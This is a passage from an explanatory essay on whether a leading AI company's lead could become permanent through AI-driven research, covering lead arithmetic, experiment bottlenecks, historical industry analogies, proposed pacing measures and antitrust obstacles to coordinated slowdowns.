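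Other suppliers limit the harm a refusal can do. In June, Anthropic's customers kept its older models and could also use other companies' models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". At present, then, a company can withhold the best model for only about a few months before a competitor offers an equal one.

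### Whether a lead could become permanent

Some people think that gap will stop closing. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI began to improve drastically faster in the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems had become good at building the next generation of AI. If the best model does the best research, the company that owns it should pull further ahead with each generation.

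Faster AI research can widen the leader's advantage in ability without lengthening its lead in time. If two companies follow the same path three months apart and the ability of their models doubles every year, the leader's model is about 19 percent better at any moment. If research speeds up until ability doubles every month, the leader's model is eight times as good, but the follower still reaches each level three months after the leader.

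Self-improvement therefore makes a lead more valuable, but it does not by itself make the lead longer. For the lead to become permanent, the leader has to use its advantage to stop the follower. It might buy up the available chips, or win so many customers that the follower cannot pay for research. It might also keep its methods so secret that the follower cannot take the same path. A model eight times better would make any of these much easier than it is now.

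Narayanan and Kapur consider such a runaway lead highly implausible, and research has so far spread quickly among the leading companies. Amodei's evidence partly supports them, because he describes the speed-up as industry-wide.

Research also needs experiments, which need chips. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on running experiments, an AI that thinks instantly only doubles the project's speed. To go faster than that, the leader would have to speed up the experiments or manage with fewer. AI may well help with that, so the need for experiments would slow the leader but not stop it.

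The leading memory-chip maker had a built-in advantage because it produced the most and so learned the most from production, yet the lead passed from American companies to Japanese ones and then to Korean ones. AI may favor its leader more strongly because, unlike memory chips, it may help design better versions of itself. In aluminum, Alcoa kept its lead for decades after its patents ran out, until a government paid for its rivals' plants.

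*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI without human direction. Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and it has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

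Amodei would prefer the leading companies to slow down together, but he concedes that some ways of doing so would be legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law is probably the main obstacle. An agreement among rivals to limit how fast they improve their products resembles a pool, and it could protect the leading companies as well as the public.
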